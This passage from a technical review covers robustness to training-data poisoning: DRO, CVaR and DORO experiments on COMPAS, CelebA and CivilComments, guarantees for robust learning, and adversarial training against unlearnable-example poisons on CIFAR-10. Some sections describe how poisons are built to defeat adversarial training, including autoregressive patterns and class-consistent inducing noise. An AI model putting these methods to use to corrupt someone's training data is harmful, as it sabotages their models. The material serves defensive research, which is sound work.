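The worst-case guarantee can still hold. If the attacker only added examples, the adversary can recover the clean data by giving the added examples no weight, and the budget allows this whenever $\alpha$ is at most $1 - \varepsilon$. CVaR is then an upper bound on the loss over the clean examples, but training to reduce this bound can still increase the clean loss, as in the example with nine zeros and a ten.

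### Outliers and wrong labels in COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues began studying outliers after finding that DRO often did worse than ordinary training on real data, and that its accuracy fluctuated during training. They investigated this on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, with 5,049 training examples. They trained a small neural network separately with ordinary training, CVaR and $\chi^2$-DRO, and measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of four overlapping groups: white defendants, other defendants, men and women.

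On the original data, both DRO methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training on both measures. Their own losses fell steadily on both training and test data, so the lower accuracy was due to the objective being optimised, not a failure to optimise it.

Zhai and colleagues then removed suspected outliers. They trained a network in the ordinary way, deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, and did this five times, with a new network each time. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO became accurate and stable. Finally, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

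The deletion experiment is harder to interpret than it looks. Even the best model in the paper predicts reoffending correctly only about 70% of the time, so such a model would probably misclassify roughly 1,500 of the 5,049 training examples. Most of the 1,000 deleted examples probably came from that group. Some may have been recording errors, but many were presumably accurate records of people who did not do what the statistics suggested. Deleting them makes the data artificially easy to predict, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove good examples. The experiment with flipped labels is better evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

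These were natural outliers and random label flips, not crafted poison. An attacker's obvious strategy against CVaR is to supply examples that no reasonable model can fit. Their loss stays above the cut-off throughout training, so they keep their extra weight.

Clean-label poison like that of *Witches' Brew* could behave differently. If the network fits it well, its loss drops below the cut-off and CVaR gives it no weight. CVaR might then weaken the attack, at least until the attacker designs poison with a higher loss. The COMPAS experiments do not test this.

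### A result that points the other way

*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) reports that putting more weight on the worst loss helped against wrong labels. Its uncertainty set has three budgets. One allows a small change to every example, another allows some reweighting to cover sampling error, and the third, meant for poisoning, lets the adversary replace a fixed share of the data completely. Used alone, the third budget moves that share of the weight from the best-fitted examples to the worst loss that any data point could have. The training program cannot search all possible data points, so it uses the worst loss in the current batch.

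This looks likely to amplify errors. Suppose a batch of 100 images contains ten wrong labels and the replaced share is 10%. If a mislabelled image has the highest loss, the total weight on wrong labels rises from 10% to 20%.

The team trained on a random quarter of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and flipped 10% of the labels at random. Over ten trials, ordinary training had an average test error of 28.8%. Their full method and the version with only the replacement budget both averaged 25.3%, with a worst trial of 27.1%, so the tuning procedure had probably switched off the other two budgets. Reweighting alone averaged 28.4%, hardly better than ordinary training.

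It isn't clear why this result differs so much from the COMPAS one, but one likely reason is the strength of the method. Bennouna and colleagues chose the budgets using held-out data, and when they tried replacement shares of 5%, 10% and 20% in a related test, too large a share made the model worse. With a small share, most of the clean images keep their ordinary weight, whereas CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ gives no weight to four-fifths of the data. The tasks also differ. An image network can eventually fit nearly every training picture, so few correctly labelled images stay in the tail, while much of the COMPAS tail is people whom no model predicts well. The result is a reason not to assume that every worst-case method amplifies errors, but because the flips were again random, it provides little evidence about a deliberate attack.

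Bennouna and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the attacker controls less than the replacement share, the robust training loss exceeds the test loss for every possible setting of the parameters at once, with a probability of at least

$$1 - e^{-rn + O(1)}$$

Here $r$ is the reweighting budget. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is unusual, and useful for neural networks. But the $O(1)$ term grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the whole space of possible examples. For photographs with thousands of pixel values, that number is enormous unless real photographs fill only a very small part of the space. So the theorem probably gives no useful probability at the size of CIFAR-10. The training loss did stay above the test loss in the experiments, which is encouraging but not a proof.

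### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues' remedy is called DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimization. The developer picks a share $\varepsilon$ of the data to distrust, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \ \min_{P'} \ \max_{Q \in U(P')} L(\theta; Q) \qquad \text{where } \hat P = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon \tilde P$$

$P'$ is what remains after removing a share $\varepsilon$ of the received data, and $\tilde P$ is the part removed. The learner first makes the most favourable removal and then prepares for the worst case around what remains, which matches the order of moves.

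In practice, each training step does the following:

1. It takes a batch of examples and computes their losses.
2. It sorts the losses and sets aside the highest share $\varepsilon$.
3. It finds the best cut-off $\eta$ for the remaining examples.
4. It changes the parameters slightly to reduce the worst-case loss on those examples.

With the ten losses above and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method sets aside the example with loss 4.6. CVaR on the remaining nine, still with $\alpha = 0.2$, is 0.6, compared with 2.8 on all ten. An example set aside in one step can return in a later one if the model comes to fit it.

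The team tested DORO on COMPAS without added errors and on two much larger data sets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task is to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones. CelebA and CivilComments each have 16 groups. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | $\chi^2$-DRO | $\chi^2$-DRO with DORO |
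|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved worst-group accuracy every time, although some of the gains are within the margin of error. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, CVaR's average accuracy varied between passes through the data with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, and DORO reduced this to 4.0. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO consistently improved average accuracy too, but with $\chi^2$-DRO on CelebA it fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. Both figures are far below the 95.0% of ordinary training, because these methods lose accuracy on the other groups when they optimise for the worst one.

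Getting these results took information that a developer may not have. The researchers used a validation set that recorded each example's groups to choose the settings and when to stop training, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without it. In one CelebA test, worst-group accuracy peaked when they distrusted 0.5% of the data ($\varepsilon = 0.5\%$) and fell when they distrusted more. They suspect that about 0.5% of the data set really is noise.

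An attacker would exploit an $\varepsilon$ that is too small. Suppose the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 1%, the attacker controls 2% of the data, and the poison has the highest losses. DORO discards half of the poison. The other half then has the highest losses in the remaining data, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it gets about ten times its ordinary weight. Even with the right $\varepsilon$, an attacker can aim for losses slightly below those of the rarest genuine examples, so that DORO discards those examples instead.

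Zhai and colleagues prove guarantees that hold under arbitrary contamination, including crafted poison. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is at least the true poisoning fraction and that very large losses are rare on the clean data. If they bound only the average squared loss on the clean data, the minimiser of the DORO objective has a clean CVaR within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the best possible, and no method can improve on that rate. Stronger assumptions about large losses give better rates.

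A further theorem bounds the loss of the worst group by the larger of two quantities, three times the DORO objective and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the root-mean-square loss on clean data. This bound can be very loose. For a smallest group of 10% and a poisoning fraction of 1%, the second quantity is about $3.0\,\sigma$. The assumption on $\sigma$ already implies, without any training method, that no such group's loss can exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about $3.2\,\sigma$.

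Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the theorems describe the exact minimiser of the DORO objective, but there is no proof that the algorithm gets near it. Zhai and colleagues themselves say that finding the minimiser is generally hard for neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) concludes that heuristic methods such as reweighting usually do not work as expected when the data distribution changes. Researchers still combine DRO with filtering. For example, in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) add a filter for poorly fitted examples to a different form of DRO.

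### A proof that covers the algorithm

Li and colleagues excluded neural networks so that they could give a guarantee for an algorithm that people can run in practice. Their learner must minimise the clean loss plus a penalty on the weights, using only the poisoned sample.

Their solution uses the fact that a convex curve is the upper edge of all the straight lines that touch it from below. The algorithm keeps one such line for each example, with a slope $v_i$ that shows how strongly the example pulls on its prediction. When the algorithm updates the weights, the inputs matter only through a single average:

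$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N v_i x_i$$

Li and colleagues replace this average with a robust estimate. The algorithm then updates the weights, updates each slope from its own example, and repeats.

The slope updates use the raw data, including the poisoned examples. Each poisoned example directly affects only its own slope, which can't exceed $\zeta$ because the loss is Lipschitz. The share of corrupted vectors therefore stays within what the robust average can tolerate. The proof compares the real run with a hypothetical run on only the good data, and shows that both can produce the same weights at every step.

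In full, the square-root limit on the excess worst-case loss is a constant times

$$\sigma \, \zeta \, \|w^\star\| \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $w^\star$ are the best weights and $\sigma$ limits the spread of the clean inputs in every direction. The square root comes from how well poison can hide. A share $\varepsilon$ of the points can lie at a distance of $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the mean without making the spread much larger than clean data might have. Together they shift the mean by $\varepsilon \times \sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon} = \sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. At a poisoning fraction of 1%, that means points ten times $\sigma$ away and a shift of a tenth of $\sigma$.

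The assumptions are mild for a theorem of this kind. The clean inputs must have limited spread, the loss must be convex and Lipschitz, and the attacker must control less than half of the data. The labels can follow any pattern. The sample size must grow roughly in proportion to the number of features divided by $\varepsilon$, so a thousand features and 1% poisoned data require roughly 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This scales far better than the $n^{-1/p}$ rate in Farokhi's guarantee.

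The factor $\|w^\star\|$ makes the guarantee poor for problems that need large weights. For support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, Li and colleagues can remove this factor by also assuming that the clean inputs do not bunch together too much. The error then grows with the fourth root of the poisoning fraction, which at 1% is 0.32 instead of 0.1. As with DORO, the developer also has to give the algorithm a value for $\varepsilon$, and the paper's main text reports no experiments that show how the algorithm behaves when that value is wrong.

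## Adversarial training as protection against small changes to training data

DORO and the algorithm from Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a limited share of the examples but can change them in any way. Adversarial training is suited to defending against an attacker who can change every example, but only slightly. Filtering fails against this second attacker because removing all the poisoned examples would leave nothing to train on.

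Many of the papers that design such poison present it as a privacy tool. A photographer or a social media company could add faint changes to images before publishing them, so that anyone who scrapes the images and trains on them gets a useless model. Researchers call these images "unlearnable examples". Technically this is an availability attack, and whoever adds the changes is the attacker, whatever their motive.

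### The algorithm

The usual version of adversarial training comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It aims to solve

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le r} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

where $r$ is the training radius and $\delta_i$ is the change to example $i$. For images, the training program does the following:

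1. It takes a batch of images and shifts every pixel by a random amount within the training radius.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If this takes a pixel further than $r$ from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. It updates the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then discards those images and takes the next batch.

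Steps 2 to 4 are known as projected gradient descent. Shaham and colleagues' version takes only one gradient step. With seven gradient steps, a common choice, each weight update needs eight passes through the network instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

Madry and colleagues wanted to protect trained models from attackers who alter the inputs. Their method trains the model to give the same answer for every input within the training radius of each training image.

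Adversarial training computes new changes to the images against the current model at every step. Training on poison also uses images that someone has altered to mislead a network, but the poison stays fixed, and the model only has to fit those exact images, as Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*.

### The bound on the clean loss

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, gave a reason to expect the same algorithm to work against poisoned training data. Let $x_i$ be a clean image, $x_i'$ its poisoned version and $s$ the poison radius. The poisoned image is within $s$ of the clean one, so the clean one is also within $s$ of the poisoned one. If the training radius $r$ is at least $s$, the inner maximisation searches a region that contains the clean image. The largest loss in that region can't be smaller than the loss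 on the clean image:

$$L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \ \le \ \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(f_\theta(x_i' + \delta), y_i)$$

The adversarial loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the clean data. This follows from applying the general worst-case argument to each image and averaging over all the examples.

Tao and colleagues state the theorem for distributions, using a version of Wasserstein distance that limits how far every example can move, not just the average distance. The adversary therefore can't move a tiny fraction of the data a huge distance, which made the worst case infinite for some losses under an average limit.

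The theorem requires intact labels and a known limit on the size of the changes, measured in the same way as the training radius, so it does not cover the white-square backdoor. If the training radius is too small, the clean images may lie outside the region, in which case the bound fails. If it is too large, the bound holds but may be very loose.

A real training run also differs from the setting of the theorem in two ways. The gradient steps may miss the worst change within the radius, so the reported loss may be lower than the true adversarial loss. The developer also has a finite sample, so a low adversarial loss on the training images doesn't guarantee a low one on new images. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their defence relies on this kind of generalisation and that a proper analysis of it is missing.

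The theorem also doesn't establish whether any model can achieve a small adversarial loss. If two poisoned images with different labels are less than $2r$ apart, the point halfway between them is in both regions, and the model can't give both labels a high probability there. Giving each label a probability of one half makes both losses there 0.69, which is the lowest possible average.

Even without poison, the guarantee can be far below the real accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 98 CIFAR-10 models built to withstand changes of 8/255 (8 brightness steps out of 255). On average, they classified 87.5% of normal test images correctly, but only 53.4% after a strong standard attack altered them. For a typical model in this group, the worst-case argument would guarantee an accuracy of about 53% at best.

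A bound on the average loss also does little to rule out a targeted attack, because one wrong answer barely changes the average. Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend against such attacks by simulating the poison during training.

### Why the same mechanism protects and costs accuracy

Tao and colleagues analyse an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature has an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class, and many weak features have averages of only +0.01 or −0.01. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but 10,000 of them together are as informative as the strong one. The best classifier then has an accuracy of 92%, according to their formulas.

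An attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.02 in the wrong direction, so that its average is −0.01 for the +1 class and +0.01 for the other. Although the shift is tiny compared with the noise, the best classifier for the poisoned data treats every weak feature as evidence for the wrong class, and it is right only 50% of the time on clean data.

With a training radius of 0.02, the inner maximisation can reverse any weak feature again, so the best robust linear classifier uses only the strong feature and gets 84% on clean data. It would also get 84% if nobody had poisoned the training data, because the inner maximisation could reverse the weak features in clean data too. Adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on faint signals, and in this example that lowers its accuracy by eight percentage points when the training data is clean.

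### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images. Six attacks each changed the training images by up to 8/255 and left the labels unchanged. One attack trains a separate network to generate the changes. Four use gradients from an ordinary classifier to make images look more like a wrong class or more like their own, with either a separate change for each image or one pattern for the whole class. The last adds the same random pattern to every image of a class.

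The team then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, using ordinary training, training with random noise added to the images, or adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. The figures are percentage accuracies on clean test images.

| Poison | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| Changes from a trained generator | 15.8 | 17.1 | 82.8 |
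| Towards a wrong class, image by image | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
| Towards the right class, image by image | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| Towards a wrong class, one pattern per class | 9.4 | 10.5 | 86.4 |
| Towards the right class, one pattern per class | 13.6 | 14.4 | 83.2 |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

The random patterns take a few seconds to make, yet they reduce ordinary training to guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. This happens because the network learns to recognise the patterns and ignores the pictures. Adversarial training prevents this because the inner maximisation can subtract the pattern from any image. Adding random noise of the same size instead hardly helps, so the gradient steps are essential.

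Adversarial training gave almost the same accuracy with and without poison. Accuracy was slightly higher on two of the poisoned data sets than on the clean one, but the team ran each experiment only once, so the difference is probably due to chance. More importantly, all six attacks were aimed at ordinary training, and later attackers have designed poison that works despite adversarial training.

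Fowl and colleagues ran a similar test from the attacker's side. They took a network trained on clean data and changed each image until the network classified it as a particular wrong class, such as a dog as a cat, but kept the correct label. A new network trained on these images learns to associate cat-like details with the label "dog". Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 7.25%, which is worse than random guessing.

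Adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.0%. None of the other six defences that Fowl and colleagues tried, including blurring the images, blending pairs of images, and adding noise to the training gradients, got above 25%. They list the success of adversarial training as a limitation of their attack and write that this defence appeared to work against every availability attack on deep networks up to then.

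Tao and colleagues, however, mention earlier experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger. A plausible reason is that a network trained to ignore faint details relies more on bold ones, such as a white square.

### Choosing the training radius

The theorem requires a training radius at least as large as the poison radius, but in practice a smaller one often works better. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 images at several radii. The table shows accuracy on clean test images for three of their poisons. The error-minimising poison makes images so easy to fit that the network can fit them without learning much of their content.

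| Training radius (out of 255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 94.5 | 92.0 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| Error-minimising poison | 24.2 | 52.8 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Fowl and colleagues' poison | 11.2 | 22.5 | 88.1 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
| Autoregressive poison | 17.4 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 84.5 |

A radius of 4 gives 88.1% against Fowl and colleagues' poison, over five points more than the full radius of 8, but a radius of 2 gives only 22.5%. A developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like risks much more with a radius that is too small than with one that is slightly too large.

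*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) introduced the autoregressive poison, which an attacker can generate without a neural network or access to the rest of the data. The attacker fills the first two rows and columns of a pattern with random numbers, computes each remaining value as a weighted sum of its neighbours, using fixed weights specific to each class, and then cuts off the random edges. The patterns look like noise to a person, but a small filter of the kind image networks learn can separate the classes perfectly.

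Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the length of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Their poison had a length of 1 and, with no defence, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 11.8%.

| Training radius (length) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 87.1 | 84.8 | 81.2 | 77.0 |
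| Error-minimising poison | 70.7 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 79.1 |
| Autoregressive poison | 33.2 | 57.1 | 81.3 | 79.1 |

When the training radius is half the poison radius, the poison has almost no effect, and a larger training radius only reduces accuracy. This fits the 92.5% accuracy that Zhu and colleagues report for the same kind of poison at a radius of 2/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 0.43.

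Tao and colleagues also found that the best training radius was below the poison radius. With poison of length 0.5, the best radius was about 0.4 for gradient-based patterns shared by a class, 0.25 for changes made image by image, and 0.1 for random patterns. The theorem gives a radius that is sufficient for the bound, but a smaller one can work. Presumably the inner maximisation only has to weaken the poison until the picture's content is the more reliable clue.

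Results at small radii vary a lot between laboratories. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, also tested a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They report 87.0% for the error-minimising poison, where Zhu and colleagues found 52.8%, and 71.1% for the autoregressive one, where Zhu and colleagues found 92.5%. At 8/255 the two teams' results differ by only about four points on the error-minimising poison, but still by 13 on the autoregressive one. The reason isn't clear, but small differences in training settings may determine whether a network learns the poison before it learns the real image features.

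Choosing far too large a radius also reduces accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests on clean data, accuracy fell from 80.6% at a radius of 8/255 to 60.2% at 16/255.

The shape of the region that the inner maximisation searches also matters. Tao and colleagues used a data set in which every image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. A 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so a network can ignore the photograph. After ordinary training, one network was right only 49.1% of the time when the researchers shuffled the digits. Adversarial training with the same radius for the whole image, which earlier researchers had tried, gave 51.6%. When Tao and colleagues allowed the inner maximisation to change the digit without limit but not the photograph, accuracy rose to 91.2%. This required knowing where the misleading clue was, which a developer facing an unknown attacker usually doesn't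 know.

### The price on larger data sets

In Tao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on clean data by about nine points. Fowl and colleagues warn that the drop can be much larger on ImageNet, which has over a million larger images in 1,000 classes. They cite a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-18. They don't give the training radius, but it was probably 8/255, the same as for their poison.

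More recent figures are better, though most are for smaller radii. *FrameShield* (2025) cites a fall from 75.8% to 65.8% for a robust ResNet-50. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 64.0% for the same architecture after standard adversarial training, using three gradient steps instead of ten to save computing time.

Bunzel makes the broadest comparison. Thirty ImageNet models built to withstand changes of 4/255 averaged 73.1% accuracy on normal images, 8.5 points lower than the same architectures with ordinary training. The largest gap was 20.5 points, and one robust model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from older training recipes, so the gap to a well-trained current model is probably larger. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the average gap at 8/255 was 14.0 points among models with an exact architectural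 match.

These figures show the drawbacks of adversarial training on ImageNet, not how well it protects against poisoning there. Fowl and colleagues poisoned ImageNet and reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 1.45%, but they tested adversarial training only on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues found that adversarial training helped against all six attacks on ImageNet data, but they used only two classes, with 2,600 training images and 100 test images.

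Some papers make the defence look weaker than it is by combining the damage from the poison with the accuracy that adversarial training loses even on clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poison reached 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original images. The comparison seems to be with ordinary training, in which case part of the gap would remain even if the poison had no effect.

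### When the price is worth paying

Consider the generator attack in Tao and colleagues' table. Adversarial training costs 9.4 points if the data are clean and gains 67.1 points if the attacker has poisoned all of them. A developer who cares only about expected accuracy should use it if the probability of such an attack exceeds

$$\frac{9.4}{9.4 + 67.1} \approx 12\%$$

This is too favourable to adversarial training, because the developer can first train in the ordinary way and measure the accuracy on a small set of trusted images. An accuracy of 16% would reveal the attack at once, so the developer needs adversarial training only when the data has been poisoned.

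The calculation also assumes that the attacker poisons every image. Liu and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images. When 70% of the images were poisoned, accuracy was between 83.0% and 87.4% for all eight poisons they tried, because the network learned from the remaining clean images. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached only 80.6% on completely clean data. For these poisons, adversarial training at the full radius gives higher accuracy than ordinary training only when the attacker controls roughly four-fifths of the data or more.

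JPEG compression may protect as well as adversarial training, and it adds almost no computing time. Liu and colleagues heavily compressed the poisoned images, which destroys much of the faint detail, and then used ordinary training. With every image poisoned, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 83.4% across the eight poisons, compared with 71.7% to 82.7% for adversarial training at 8/255. However, compression gives no bound on the clean loss, and an attacker who expects it could look for changes that survive it.

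## Poisons designed to defeat adversarial training

Earlier poisons targeted ordinary training, but from 2021 onwards several teams designed poisons to defeat adversarial training. Some tried to lower the trained model's accuracy on clean images. Others tried to make the model easy to fool with doctored inputs after deployment, without lowering that accuracy.

### Robust and non-robust features

In this literature, a feature is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. A robust feature still indicates the right label after the worst change to the input within a given radius. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered inputs, but a change within the radius can make it indicate a wrong label. At a radius of 8/255, the shape of a dog's head is presumably robust, while a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs is not. In the artificial problem with one strong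 feature and 10,000 weak ones, only the strong feature was robust.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) uses this distinction to explain why the earlier poisons failed. An attacker usually crafts poison by changing each image until the output of a network trained on clean data, the crafting model, moves in the desired direction. If the crafting model had ordinary training, small changes move its output mostly through non-robust features, so the poison consists of those. A network given ordinary training on the poison learns these features easily. Fowl and colleagues found that their victim networks could not even classify the clean originals of the images they were trained on. But adversarial training can reverse such features at every step, so the network learns to ignore them.

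Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they write that ordinary training extracts only non-robust features, since the best ordinary classifier in the artificial problem used both robust and non-robust ones. But their experiment supports the main point. They used Fowl and colleagues' method to make one poison with an ordinary crafting model and another with an adversarially trained one, then adversarially trained new networks on each. The first poison had almost no effect. The second cut accuracy under attack (accuracy on test images that a standard attack has altered by up to 8/255) from about 50% to about 30%.

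### Inducing noise

Wang and colleagues compared five rules for choosing which wrong class each image should come to resemble, and found that robust features defeated adversarial training only when every image of a class was given the same wrong class. Poisons made with two of the rules did this, so that every dog, for example, acquired features of a frog, and they cut accuracy under attack to between 30% and 35%. Adversarial training coped with the other three rules, which could pick different wrong classes for two images of the same class.

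The consistency matters because it teaches the network a false rule. If every image labelled "dog" contains frog features too strong for the inner maximisation to remove, the network learns to identify dogs by frog features, which clean test photographs of dogs don't contain.

The last improvement was to craft the poison on a network that was being trained on the poison, rather than one already trained on clean data. With this change, accuracy under attack fell from 31.4% to 0.6%. The team calls the resulting poison adversarially inducing noise.

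With a poison radius of 32/255 and the usual training radius of 8/255, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.1% to 56.5%. The same network withstood attack on the poisoned training images more than 95% of the time, compared with about 70% for a network trained and measured on clean data. A developer who checked only the training figures would therefore think training had gone unusually well.

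A poison radius of 32/255 is an eighth of the full brightness range and four times the training radius. Wang and colleagues maintain that the pictures keep their meaning, but noise of that size is probably visible. The large radius accounts for part of the poison's effect. When they enlarged the older error-minimising poison to 32/255, it cut accuracy under attack to 13.3%, although clean accuracy stayed at 73.4%.

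They also varied the training radius. The figures are percentages.

| Training radius (out of 255) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no poison | 92.6 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 67.9 | 34.5 |
| Accuracy, inducing noise | 18.1 | 22.2 | 56.5 | 67.4 | 32.5 |
| Under attack, no poison | 29.3 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 29.4 |
| Under attack, inducing noise | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 44.3 | 27.8 |

With adversarial training at a radius of 16/255, half the poison radius, the poison hardly affects clean accuracy. But training at that radius lowers clean accuracy by 17 points even without poison, so the attacker has still forced the developer to accept a much worse model.

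Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, explain why the gap between the two radii matters. If the attacker adds one fixed pattern to all images of a class, the inner maximisation can reduce the pattern at each pixel by at most the training radius, and the remainder can still reveal the class. They added random class patterns of 8/255 to CIFAR-10, and a linear classifier built from the patterns labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. Adversarial training at 8/255 therefore leaves at least 8/255 of a 16/255 pattern, which is enough to mislead it.

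They also prove that, for any data set that meets a condition on its size, such a poison exists when the poison radius is four times the training radius. The condition is hard to meet with small images. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 colour values per image and 50,000 training images, it holds only for training radii above about 48/255, so the theorem does not cover the radii people use.

### Attacking robustness and leaving accuracy alone

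Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, re-examined the defence that some of them had proposed a year earlier. They asked whether a network adversarially trained on poisoned data still resists doctored inputs, which was the original purpose of adversarial training. They call poisoning intended to weaken this resistance a stability attack.

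Their analysis uses an artificial problem like the one in the 2021 paper. One robust feature averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, and many non-robust features average only $+\eta$ or $-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, 30,000 non-robust features and noise with a standard deviation of 1/3, the best ordinary classifier uses every feature and is almost always right on clean inputs. Its accuracy falls below 1% if an adversary can shift each feature by 0.02 at test time. A classifier that uses only the robust feature stays above 99% with or without these shifts, and adversarial training on clean data finds that classifier.

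Now let an attacker shift every feature in the training data by $s = 0.02$ towards the *right* class. The non-robust averages for the +1 class rise from 0.01 to 0.03. Adversarial training at a radius of $r = 0.02$ shifts them back down:

$$\eta + s - r \;=\; 0.01 + 0.02 - 0.02 \;=\; 0.01$$

The same happens to the robust feature, which goes from 1 to 1.02 and back to 1. The poison exactly cancels the inner maximisation, so the learner in effect trains normally on clean data and produces a classifier that is accurate but vulnerable to adversarial examples.

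Shifting the features towards the wrong class, as in the 2021 example, would be harmless here, because the learner would again rely on the robust feature.

To make the classifier ignore the non-robust features, the learner needs a training radius of at least $s + \eta$, or 0.03 in this example. For data in general, Tao and colleagues prove that $2s$ is always enough to guarantee against test-time changes of up to $s$. A doctored version of a clean image lies within $s$ of that image, which lies within $s$ of its poisoned version $x_i'$. So

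$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le s} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le 2s} L(f_\theta(x_i' + \delta), y_i)$$

As before, this is useful only if training can make the right-hand side small.

They tested the attack with both radii at 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test images and under AutoAttack, a strong combination of standard attacks. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

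| Data set | Clean images, no poison | Clean images, poison | Under attack, no poison | Under attack, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 88.1 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
| SVHN | 94.0 | 96.1 | 50.5 | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2 | 62.2 | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3 | 55.9 | 18.5 | 12.5 |

The poison made the networks more accurate on clean images, as the analysis predicts, because they went back to using non-robust features. This would not harm a developer who adopted adversarial training only to protect against poisoning. But a developer who needs a model that resists doctored inputs would get a worse one, and ordinary test results would not reveal the problem. Four earlier poisons had little effect on accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which stayed between 44.8% and 47.3%, compared with 47.0% without poison.

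Increasing the training radius to 14/255 repaired the damage. Accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%, slightly higher than standard adversarial training achieves on clean data, and clean accuracy was 80.0%. Tao and colleagues recommend a training radius of about 1.5 to 1.75 times the poison radius. They acknowledge that finding the right value takes many compute-intensive training runs and that the developer loses some clean accuracy.

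### Entangled features

Inducing noise works only when the poison radius is well above the training radius, and stability attacks don't lower clean accuracy. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) lowered clean accuracy with both radii at 8/255, where the proven bound applies. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 13.31 percentage points, which is about seven times the drop from earlier attacks and equal to the drop from discarding 83% of the training data.

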